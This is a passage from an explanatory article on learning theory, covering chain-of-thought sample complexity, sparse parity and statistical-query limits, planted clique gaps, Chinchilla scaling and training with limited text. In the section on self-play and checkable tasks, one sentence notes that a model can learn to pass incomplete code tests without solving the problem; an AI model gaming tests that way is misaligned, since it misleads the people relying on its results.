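If the examples show every step, the chain for the prompt of 100 zeros includes all of digits 101 to 200, so that one example is enough to answer all 100 prompts.

When the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps T, as it does here, but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues prove that practically any slower rate is also possible. For example, if ones can appear only at square-numbered positions, counted from an unknown starting point, the VC dimension grows as √T. A chain of 10,000 steps then has a VC dimension of 100 instead of 10,000. They also prove that no single measure of a class, comparable to the VC dimension, can be used to predict these slower rates in general.

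When the examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps, T, as long as the next-token rule has a finite VC dimension. Each chain contains T examples of that rule, each consisting of the text so far and the token that follows. An earlier bound by Joshi and colleagues grew with the logarithm of T.

In July, Li (2026) proved a stronger version in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Even if one wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong, learning the chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token requires in the worst case. But for every new prompt, Li's method must build a graph of all the chains that the possible rules could generate, which takes far too much computation to be practical.

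*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same number of examples with a much simpler method when there are only two possible tokens. The method trains several models on random resamples of the examples and, at each step, writes the token that most of them predict. This works because most models are right at any given step, even if different models go wrong at different steps. For a 5% chance of failure, 16 models are enough for a chain of 1,000 steps and 26 for a chain of a million. Voting multiplies the computation per token by the number of models, but a single model can learn to imitate the vote from extra prompts without answers.

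Altabaa and colleagues assume that a developer can find a model that reproduces every step of every training example, which may take a lot of computation. The theorems also count chains rather than tokens, so they leave out the work of writing 1,000 steps for each 1,000-step example and the computation needed to process them. All three papers assume that the examples contain no mistakes and that each prompt has one correct output, but a mathematical theorem can have many valid proofs.

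Developers training a reward model, which scores solutions written by another model, can label each step as right or wrong, or only the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on the same mathematics solutions with different labels, by having each one pick the best of 500 attempts. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, partly because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even when it got there through faulty reasoning.

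*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that scoring only the final result need not require substantially more examples than scoring each step, provided the training data cover enough of the situations the trained system will meet. This is compatible with the secret-string example because the learner there has no access to the steps, whereas a reward model receives every step of a solution and lacks only a separate score for each one.

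## When the data suffice but the computation does not

A learner with enough examples still has to find the rule that fits them, and for some tasks that search is the main obstacle. One example is the earlier switch panel, now with 1,000 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of five unknown switches are up. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a parity.

There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five switches from 1,000. If someone sets the switches at random, a wrong choice predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so each result eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 43 results, about one wrong choice remains on average. After 50, the chance that any remains is below 1%.

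Testing every candidate at a billion a second takes up to 2.3 hours. If ten switches control the lamp instead of five, the learner needs about 78 results instead of 43, but the same search takes up to 8 million years. A better search splits the group in two. For five switches, it lists every trio and every pair, then looks for a trio and a pair whose combined predictions match the record. This takes about 170 million steps instead of 8 trillion. But for ten switches, it has to list every group of five, which takes about 8 trillion steps.

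### Why noise defeats the fast method

With about 1,000 results, a much faster method works. Each switch is assigned an unknown that is 1 if the switch controls the lamp and 0 if it doesn't. Each result is then an equation in which the unknowns for the switches that were up have an odd sum if the lamp was lit and an even sum if it wasn't. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, combines these equations to remove one unknown at a time. With 1,000 unknowns it takes about a billion steps, no matter how many switches control the lamp. Ten more results than switches are almost always enough.

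The method fails if the record contains mistakes. Suppose a loose contact makes the lamp show the wrong state 10% of the time. Each elimination step adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

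½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

At 10% noise, a sum of ten labels is right 55% of the time. For a sum of 100 labels, the probability of being right exceeds one half by only about one in ten billion, and elimination typically adds up hundreds of labels.

The noise has much less effect on how much data the learner needs. In principle about 80 results contain enough information, and with 150 the right five switches are almost always the best fit. But the learner now has to find the choice of switches that disagrees with the fewest results. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a widespread belief that when k of n switches matter, the number of steps this takes grows as n^(ck) for some constant c. The constant can be below one, as in a method Gregory Valiant found in 2012 that takes about n^(0.8k) steps instead of nᵏ.

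Blum and colleagues found a partial remedy for the case where any number of switches may matter. Their method collects enough results to find pairs with identical settings on a block of switches. Adding the two results in such a pair cancels the block. After a few rounds only one switch is left, and the method has added up so few labels that their sum still carries information. This reduces the number of steps from about 2ⁿ to 2 raised to a multiple of n/log n. With 1,000 switches, the method adds up only about 16 labels at a time, but it needs around 2²⁰⁰ results.

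### Statistical queries

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the average error on a batch of examples. In the 1990s Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, which describes what an algorithm can learn from such averages. The algorithm can only query how often a random example has some property, such as "switch 17 is up and the lamp is lit", without seeing any individual example. Each answer is accurate only to within a tolerance τ, which can be achieved by averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples.

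For a parity, almost all such questions are useless. In a quarter of the examples, switch 17 is up and the lamp is lit, whether or not switch 17 controls the lamp. A guess with four of the five switches right predicts the lamp half the time, just like a guess with none right, so the learner cannot improve a guess little by little. Any one question can distinguish only about 1/τ² candidate rules from chance, so at a fixed tolerance τ the learner needs on the order of nᵏ questions. This limit holds even if P equals NP, because it comes from how little information the learner receives.

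Each component of a gradient is an average over examples, so computing it amounts to asking one statistical query. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, use this to derive a joint limit on data, network size, training time and luck. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network can succeed with probability δ only if

parameters × updates × examples > ½ × δ × (number of candidate rules)

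For five switches among 1,000, a network with a million parameters, trained for 1,000 updates, needs at least about 4,000 examples to succeed reliably and may need far more.

The limit assumes that small errors in the gradient can take whatever values most hinder learning. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that with sufficiently precise gradients, training can imitate any method that learns from individual examples, including Gaussian elimination. With batches that are large relative to the precision, training can do no more than statistical queries can. Such proofs use specially constructed networks, so they don't show that ordinary training would discover elimination.

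### What neural networks do with parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on panels of n switches, of which k mattered, with n from 10 to 30 and k from two to four. With a suitable learning rate, each design solved each case within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of updates grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the statistical query limit, though the growth became steeper on larger panels.

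The error usually stayed near 50% for most of the training, then dropped suddenly. The networks were gradually strengthening their connections to the right switches, but this had almost no effect on the error until near the end. If they had been guessing until they hit on the answer, some of the million runs would have finished unusually early, and none did. A flat training curve therefore doesn't show whether a model needs more computation or its data contain nothing to learn.

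Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs, reusing a fixed set of examples in each run. They varied the number of examples from 100 to a million and the network's width (the number of neurons in its hidden layer) from 10 to 100,000. Wider networks needed fewer examples and fewer updates, and more of their runs succeeded. Worst-case sample bounds suggest that wider networks would need more examples, because they can fit more rules.

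The proposed explanation is that a wide network searches in parallel. If each neuron starts with connections to a few randomly chosen switches, a neuron that happens to be connected to all the right ones needs far fewer examples to pick them out. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. In one of the paper's theorems, each neuron starts with s connections, the width needed grows as (n/s)ᵏ, and the number of examples grows as s^(k−1). With four hidden switches (k = 4), reducing s to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many neurons but only a thousandth as many examples.

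Longer training could also make up for a shortage of data. With barely enough examples, networks first memorised them and learned the actual rule only after much more training. On 16 ordinary tabular datasets, wide networks also tended to do better when examples were scarce, and some beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. Edelman and colleagues describe the tabular tests as preliminary.

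*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a form of gradient descent can reach the limit. The method uses only the sign of each gradient component and ignores components close to zero. It needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in the proof by Barak and colleagues. The method makes n queries per neuron with each example, which gives about nᵏ queries in total. However, each neuron raises its input to the power k, so the network's designer has to know how many switches matter.

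Even at the limit, gradient training needs an enormous number of examples. The last row of this table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method for five hidden switches among 1,000 | Examples | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Try every group, no noise | 50 | 8 trillion groups |
| Gaussian elimination, no noise | 1,010 | 1 billion steps |
| Try every group, 10% noise | 150 | 8 trillion groups, each compared with the whole record |
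| Sign-based gradient descent (Kou and colleagues) | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion queries |

### A hidden clique among a million people

A clique is a group of people who are all friends with each other. Suppose each pair of people in a network of a million has a 50% chance of being friends. Someone then picks k people at random and makes them all friends with each other. The planted clique problem is to find those k people.

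If the hidden clique is too small, nobody can tell it from cliques that arise by chance. According to Wein, the largest chance clique in a very large network of n people has about 2 log₂ n members. That formula gives 40 for a million people, but a direct count gives a size closer to 33, so a hidden clique of 40 is almost certainly the only one that large. However, a simple search that builds cliques one person at a time would encounter about 10⁴⁴ chance cliques of 20 people.

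Fast methods look for traces that the clique leaves in the whole network. Each person has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500, so the 20 or so friends added by belonging to a hidden clique of 40 are far too few to notice. Picking the people with the most friends works once the clique has several thousand members. A better method looks for the strongest overall pattern in the table of friendships, which combines evidence from everyone at once, and it works for cliques as small as about √n, or 1,000. Guessing a few members in advance lowers this limit a little, but each halving of the limit multiplies the running time by a power of n.

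Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018), in *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps*, describe such problems by the strength of the signal, which may depend on the size of the clique, the number of examples or the level of noise. If the signal is below the statistical threshold, no method can recover the answer. Between that threshold and a higher, computational one lies the statistical–computational gap, where some method can recover the answer but no fast method can. Nobody can yet prove where the computational threshold lies, so researchers estimate it from the best known fast methods.

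| Region | Hidden clique among a million people | Ten hidden switches among 1,000, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the data don't identify the answer | Below about 35 to 40 members | Below about 78 results |
| Hard: a long search succeeds, but no known fast method does | About 40 to 1,000 members | About 78 to 1,000 results |
| Easy: a known fast method succeeds | Above about 1,000 members | Above about 1,000 results |

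Researchers have found similar regions in many other problems, such as dividing a network into communities. Wein points out that these gaps typically appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the amount of data. They tend not to appear in traditional statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as the sample grows.

### Evidence that the hard region is hard

A proof that no polynomial-time method can find a hidden clique of 100 people would have to cover networks of every size, with the clique growing more slowly than √n in a network of n people. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is known to be NP-hard, but that doesn't show that finding a hidden clique is hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A hidden clique of 5,000 among a million people, for example, is easy to find.

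One source of evidence is a reduction, which converts one problem into another, as in proofs of NP-hardness. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet found one for sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few measurements that vary together in noisy data. They showed that a method that could detect a much weaker signal than existing methods can would also find hidden cliques that nobody can now find quickly. Wein calls this kind of result perhaps the "gold standard". But such a reduction must turn random networks into random data with the right distribution, which is difficult unless the two problems have a similar structure.

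Other evidence comes from proving that a large family of methods, polynomials of low degree, fails. If we write 1 for each friendship in the network and 0 for each missing one, the total number of friendships is a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3, because each triangle multiplies three entries. Polynomials of degree about log n can approximate many of the best fast methods, including the search for the strongest overall pattern. If polynomials of somewhat higher degree all fail, researchers take this as a sign that every fast method fails. For planted clique, polynomials of degree up to almost (log n)² fail when the clique's size is well below √n, while degree 1 is enough to detect a clique well above that size. Wein lists dozens of problems in which the degree needed matches the best known running times.

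Cryptography provides a third reason to believe in such gaps. Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages, and so produce unlimited examples of coded messages paired with their correct decodings. A program that could learn the decoding rule from these examples would break the cipher. An RSA public key already determines the private key, so the attacker has all the necessary data but lacks a fast way to calculate one from the other. Barak and colleagues cite several encryption schemes that rely on noisy parity in the same way.

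A particular instance can still be within reach when the general problem belongs to the hard region. Trying 8 trillion groups of switches, for example, is practical. Polynomial-time methods count as "easy", but they can still need too much memory to use. The sum-of-squares method runs in polynomial time and gives some of the best known guarantees, yet *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that a modest version with 100 variables would need about a petabyte of memory.

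Maleki and colleagues also note that most of this theory assumes independent observations from simple models. Wein argues that if an idealized version of a problem is hard, the real one is probably harder. That is reasonable when the real data are only messier, but the idealized version may also leave out structure that makes the real problem easier, like the structure in circuit-checking problems that helps SAT programs solve them.

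### Supposed gaps that algorithms have closed

Gaussian elimination is the standard example of a fast method that needs less data than predicted. Suppose each equation involves three of n unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and the task is to tell whether the equations have a common solution or their right-hand sides are random. By common tests, including those based on low-degree polynomials and statistical queries, a fast method should need about n^1.5 equations, or a million for 10,000 unknowns. Elimination needs only slightly more than 10,000. But it fails if a small fixed share of the equations is wrong, and researchers believe that a fast method then does need about a million.

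The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, has closed several other supposed gaps. In one task, someone hides a list of n values, each +1 or −1, among random lists and mixes them all together. Low-degree polynomials can recover the hidden list only if the total number of lists is well below √n, which is 100 for lists of 10,000 values. In 2022 researchers showed that LLL succeeds with up to n − 1 lists, or 9,999 in the same example. Like elimination, LLL tolerates very little noise.

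Predictions of hardness are therefore more reliable for noisy data, though noise does not guarantee that they are correct. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that, for a precisely defined class of noisy and symmetrical problems, no fast method can succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. Researchers refuted the conjecture about seven years later with an example based on an error-correcting code. Wein also warns that planted clique is noiseless in one important sense, because no friendships are missing from the hidden clique.

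Lower bounds for statistical query methods can overstate how many samples an efficient algorithm needs, even when the data are noisy. Maleki and colleagues give the example of estimating a hidden pattern in a four-way table with p entries along each side. Statistical query methods need at least about p³ samples, even when the table is symmetric, but an efficient method outside that model needs only about p². For p = 100, that is a million samples compared with 10,000. So a proof that one family of methods fails is stronger evidence about that family than about methods nobody has tried.

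### How intermediate steps make learning easier

Showing the learner the steps to each answer can remove a computational barrier. Suppose that, with each result, the panel also shows whether an odd number of the first two hidden switches are up, and does the same for the first three and the first four. The learner can find the first two switches by testing 499,500 pairs, and each of the others by testing about 1,000 switches. That takes about half a million trials instead of 8 trillion, and with enough results it works even if some of the intermediate answers are wrong. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges the steps as a tree, combining the switches in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on, so that k switches need only about log₂ k levels.

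Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) that the same advantage exists for a simple model of text generation that writes one binary digit at a time. The model multiplies each of the last d digits by a weight, adds the results, and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The Tth digit it writes is its answer.

If the training examples show every digit, the learner can infer from each one whether a certain weighted sum reached the threshold. Linear programming, a standard polynomial-time method, can find weights that satisfy all these conditions. If the examples show only the final answers, a number of examples proportional to d² is still enough to identify a good rule. But the model's repeated steps can simulate any threshold circuit of a given fixed depth, and learning such circuits in polynomial time would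 make it possible to break RSA. Unless RSA is insecure and several other cryptographic assumptions are also false, no polynomial-time method can learn the model from its final answers alone.

In the secret-string example, seeing the steps greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Here, seeing the steps mainly reduces the computation needed. The known bounds on the number of examples fall only from about d² to d log T, and the 2025 paper leaves open whether even that reduction is real.

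A model may need the steps only while it is learning. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and stay accurate as training removes them, until it produces the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes the steps in stages that match the levels of the tree, and each transformer layer learns to compute one level. The trained model performs the task in a single pass, so the difficulty was in finding the rule rather than applying it. These proofs concern parities of a few hidden bits, but *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar benefit of written steps when every input bit matters.

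### When correct steps don't help

All these results assume that the steps follow a single method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies steps from several sources that always agree on the answer but reach it differently. For example, the mathematics collection MathInstruct combines 13 sets of worked solutions, some written as prose and others as programs.

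They proved that two sources can be enough to make learning hard again, even if the learner knows which source wrote each solution. In the proof, one source writes uninformative steps whenever the answer is 0, and the other whenever the answer is 1. The collection contains only these uninformative solutions, so every solution is correct, but the steps give no information beyond the answers.

The learner can still imitate each source separately and produce two solutions to a new question. At least one is very likely to be correct, but the learner has no fast way to tell which. In practice, a separate check, such as running a program, might identify a correct one.

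An unsorted mixture of solutions can also be hard to learn from when the number of sources grows with the problem size. No polynomial number of unsorted solutions is enough, although a modest number from one source would be. Developers often filter training solutions by style as well as correctness, and this result suggests one reason that could help.

Like the other cryptographic results, these are worst-case theorems that rest on unproved assumptions. One version assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids are hard for quantum computers. The construction is also designed to conceal the useful steps, which are unlikely to be so perfectly hidden in data from real sources.

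The learner can avoid the problem by choosing which questions to ask about. In the method Joshi and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper, the learner starts with many questions and their final answers. In each round it picks a small batch of questions and requests worked solutions from a single source, which may change from round to round. It then combines the predictors it learned from the different batches. A lower target error requires more questions with final answers and a few more rounds, but no more worked solutions per round.

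## Exchanging data for computation

A learner with more examples than it strictly needs can sometimes use the extra ones to avoid a long search. For example, with enough noiseless results from the panel of 1,000 switches, it can solve simultaneous equations instead of trying combinations one by one. Developers of large language models more often have the opposite problem, because they can buy computation faster than they can find new text.

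### How extra examples save time

*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) showed that a more ordinary task probably allows the same exchange. Suppose an advertiser wants to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement from their search query of up to three words. The rule gives each of the n words in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the query, and predicts a click if the total passes a threshold. Such a rule is called a halfspace, and the queries are called sparse because each contains few of the possible words. If some set of weights were always right, linear programming would find it quickly. But people are unpredictable, so no set of weights is always right, and the learner has to look for the one that is wrong least often.

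For a given accuracy, a number of examples proportional to n is enough in principle, because the VC dimension of these rules is n + 1. The fast method that Daniely and colleagues found needs a number roughly proportional to n². With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is 100 million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

With enough examples, an even simpler method can avoid searching for weights. The learner keeps a table of every possible query and records the most common outcome for each. There are on the order of n³ possible queries, so it needs about that many examples. The n² method is a compromise that groups the queries by whichever of their words comes first in the dictionary. This leaves a two-word problem in each of about n groups, and a fast method can learn each problem from roughly n examples.

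The proof that a fast method needs more than a fixed multiple of n examples depends on an assumption that Uriel Feige proposed in 2002. He assumed that when random 3-SAT instances have many conditions per variable, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell a typical instance from one in which nearly all the conditions can hold at once.

Daniely and colleagues turn each condition into a labeled example. If nearly all the conditions can hold at once, some set of weights predicts most of the examples, so a good learner will do well on examples it has not seen. If the instance is random, the labels are random too, and no learner can predict the unseen ones better than chance. A fast learner that needed few examples could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of instance quickly. The argument fails if the learner sees most of the examples, because it could then memorize their labels.

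The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 doesn't refute Feige's assumption, because it still takes more than polynomial time. A stronger assumption of the same kind would rule out fast learning with any number of examples that grows more slowly than n^1.5. Daniely and colleagues conjecture that about n^1.5 examples are enough, so their n² method may not be the best possible.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) derived a similar exchange from NP-hardness, for a task they built for the purpose. Each useful example contains a whole SAT instance and one digit of an encoded solution to it. In principle one such example is enough, because the learner can read the instance and solve it. After a number of examples proportional to the number of variables, the learner has seen most of the encoded solution and no longer needs to solve the instance.

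If no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every SAT instance, then no fast learner can succeed with only about log n examples. A sharper version of the theorem lost its support when the form of the exponential time hypothesis it assumed turned out to be false.

### The Chinchilla formula

A developer deciding between more text and more computation needs to know how much each would improve the model. The usual measure is the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

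Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a formula named after Chinchilla, a model they trained to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, even with perfect training. B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results.

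Their published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had added further error. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

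### Which resource is short

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer has 100 billion tokens of text and cannot get more, D is fixed, so extra computation goes into a larger model.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.197 | 2.372 |
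| 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.160 | 0.197 | 2.175 |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.072 | 0.197 | 2.087 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.032 | 0.197 | 2.047 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.197 | 2.015 |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the model-size term by 55% but does not change the data term, so the loss can never fall below 2.015. The last three rows are extrapolations, because the largest model used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters.

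The developer can use the same formula to test whether model size or the amount of text limits performance more. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens require the same amount of computation, so their gains can be compared directly. Starting from 1 billion parameters, the larger model would lower the loss by 0.197 and more text would lower it by only 0.112. Starting from 10 billion, the larger model would lower it by 0.088, while more text would still lower it by 0.112. The two gains are equal at about 5 billion parameters, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Below that size, the developer should use extra computation for a larger model, while well above it, performance is limited mainly by a shortage of text.

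Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of compute.

The test is only as accurate as its constants, though. With the original constants, even before rounding, the two gains for 100 billion tokens would be equal at about 2.4 billion parameters instead of 5 billion. Even in the corrected fit, the standard error of B is more than half of B. Researchers still fit the formula in the original way, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls "widely used".

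### Stretching a fixed amount of text

The constants describe models trained in the standard way, with about one pass over the text. A developer with plenty of computation can use the same text in other ways.

One way to use more computation when data is limited is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes through a text were nearly as good as new text. The gains from further passes fell quickly.

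Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They cite estimates that the computation used for pre-training, the first stage of training, grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by about 3%. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens.

With standard settings, repeating the text and enlarging the model soon stopped helping. Models began to memorise the training text and became worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with these settings was 3.75.

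Kim and colleagues fixed this with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as model size increased, and the fitted curve approaches 3.43 as size grows without limit.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with an ensemble, which combined the predictions of several models trained on the same text from different random starting points. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for any single model. One explanation is that text contains several clues to the next token, and each model learns only some of them.

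To compare the recipes, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe, using 200 million tokens | Data the standard recipe would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much | Trained |
| One regularised model of unlimited size | 2.29 times as much | Extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times as much | Trained |
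| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times as much | Extrapolated |

The figure of 5.17 comes from two extrapolations. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five models and fitted a curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. They then fitted another curve to those four estimates, which gave an estimated loss of 3.17 for infinitely large ensembles of infinitely large models. The standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to match that loss, which is within the range they tested. They predict that the saving would persist with much more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

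Saving data this way takes about 80 times as much computation as training one such model on a single pass through the text, because there are five models and each makes about 16 passes. Running the five models also takes five times as much computation as running one. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run the models by having an ensemble of eight small models generate new text, then training a single small model on this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

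They also tried ensembles when giving an existing language model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. This comparison overstates the benefit of the extra computation, because about half of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from better settings, which the 73-billion-token model did not have.

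These results show that the floor of 2.015 in the example is specific to one training method. A better method can lower it with the same text.

### Why the formula fails for repeated text

The formula's additive form is also wrong when models train on the same text many times. It predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five model sizes between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The gain was larger for larger models, because a small model lacks the capacity to use the additional text.

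They propose a formula called SoftQ, in which U is the number of different tokens in the text:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The two shortages are now inside the same bracket, so the larger one dominates and reducing the smaller one helps little. The constant ρ sets how strongly the larger one dominates. When Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the results for 400 million, SoftQ was typically off by 0.006 and the Chinchilla formula by 0.031. *Skaling* (2026) links model size and data with a different formula, which also mostly predicts losses better than the additive Chinchilla formula. A developer who repeats text should therefore use a linked formula to test which constraint binds, or try both a larger model and more text on a small scale.

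Xu and colleagues found another way to exchange computation for data. Alongside each passage, the model trains on a copy with some tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. The gain matched that from training on about 1.3 times as much text, even with strong weight decay already in use, but the method requires processing each passage twice. On one test of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

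### Training first on artificial data

If computers can generate training data, a developer might avoid the shortage of text. Several groups have first trained language models on artificial sequences, such as correctly nested brackets or the changing grids of cellular automata. A model might learn general skills this way, such as tracking connections between distant parts of a sequence, and then need less real text.

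In October 2026 Stern and colleagues reported that, with total computation held equal, replacing some of the training on real text with training on artificial data made the model worse at predicting new text. This was true for every share of computation they tested, from 1% to 10%, and even with only 100 million tokens of real text, which the model had to be trained on repeatedly. On broader tests of ability, the artificial data helped in a few small experiments but gave no consistent advantage.

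Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the benefits that earlier studies had found. Training first on data from cellular automata lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 5.4%. But changing the scale of the random numbers that training starts from lowered it by 9.0% without any artificial data, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared.

The artificial data did help when there was very little real text and training on the artificial data did not reduce the computation spent on real text. The benefit was clear at 50 and 100 million tokens of real text and gone by a billion, once the models had good starting values. Models also lost their skill at the artificial task soon after switching to real text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the prediction of real text. The largest model had 881 million parameters,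 so a benefit at much larger scales remains possible, though Stern and colleagues saw no trend towards one.

### Self-play and tasks with checkable answers

Generated data is much more useful when it comes from the task itself. In self-play, the method used to train the networks in the Hex experiment, a program learns only from games against itself, and the rules determine who won. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the games become more instructive. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of chips, and became stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time.

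To produce its own data, a program must know the rules well enough to generate new situations and be able to check the outcomes correctly with little computation. When it can do both, more computation produces more examples, so the usual distinction between a shortage of computation and a shortage of data largely disappears.

Mathematics meets both conditions when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check every step. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, trained on about 80 million problems that a language model had translated into Lean. It attempted proofs, and training reinforced the ones that Lean accepted. Code is similar because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct one.

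Games, mathematics and code are therefore limited mainly by computation, with some exceptions. Tests for code may be incomplete, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Training also stalls when every attempt fails, because the model has no successes to learn from. Someone therefore has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. Language models also usually begin by learning from human text, which gives them a reasonable first guess.

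### Data from slow or costly measurements

Nobody knows the rules that determine how a patient responds to a new drug well enough to calculate the outcome. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 27,000 patients, half of them taking the drug, and must follow each one for five years. A data centre could generate billions of chess games in that time because the rules of chess are known, but more computation would not reveal the trial's result early.

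Computation can still reduce how much measurement a task needs. Researchers can use it to choose the most informative patients for a trial or to combine its data with older records, and techniques such as ensembles can get more out of the measurements they have. Even AlphaFold depended on protein structures that laboratories had already measured. The main limit on tasks like these is usually how fast people can make and pay for observations.

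### Epiplexity and the information that computation creates

The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training program are both short, but training produces megabytes of parameters that contain useful knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. This seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, that a calculation that follows fixed rules can't add information to what it started with.

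The theorem ignores how much computation a task takes. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone and would learn nothing from watching games. A player with limited computing power can't do that, so the games contain patterns that are new and useful to them.

In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for learners with limited computation. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit T. Each program gives a description of the data in two parts, namely the program itself and the extra bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. Let P* be the program for which the total is shortest on average. Then

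epiplexity = length of P* in bits

time-bounded entropy = average of log₂ (1/P*(data))

Epiplexity measures the structure the learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than guessing. A string that repeats "01" has little of either.

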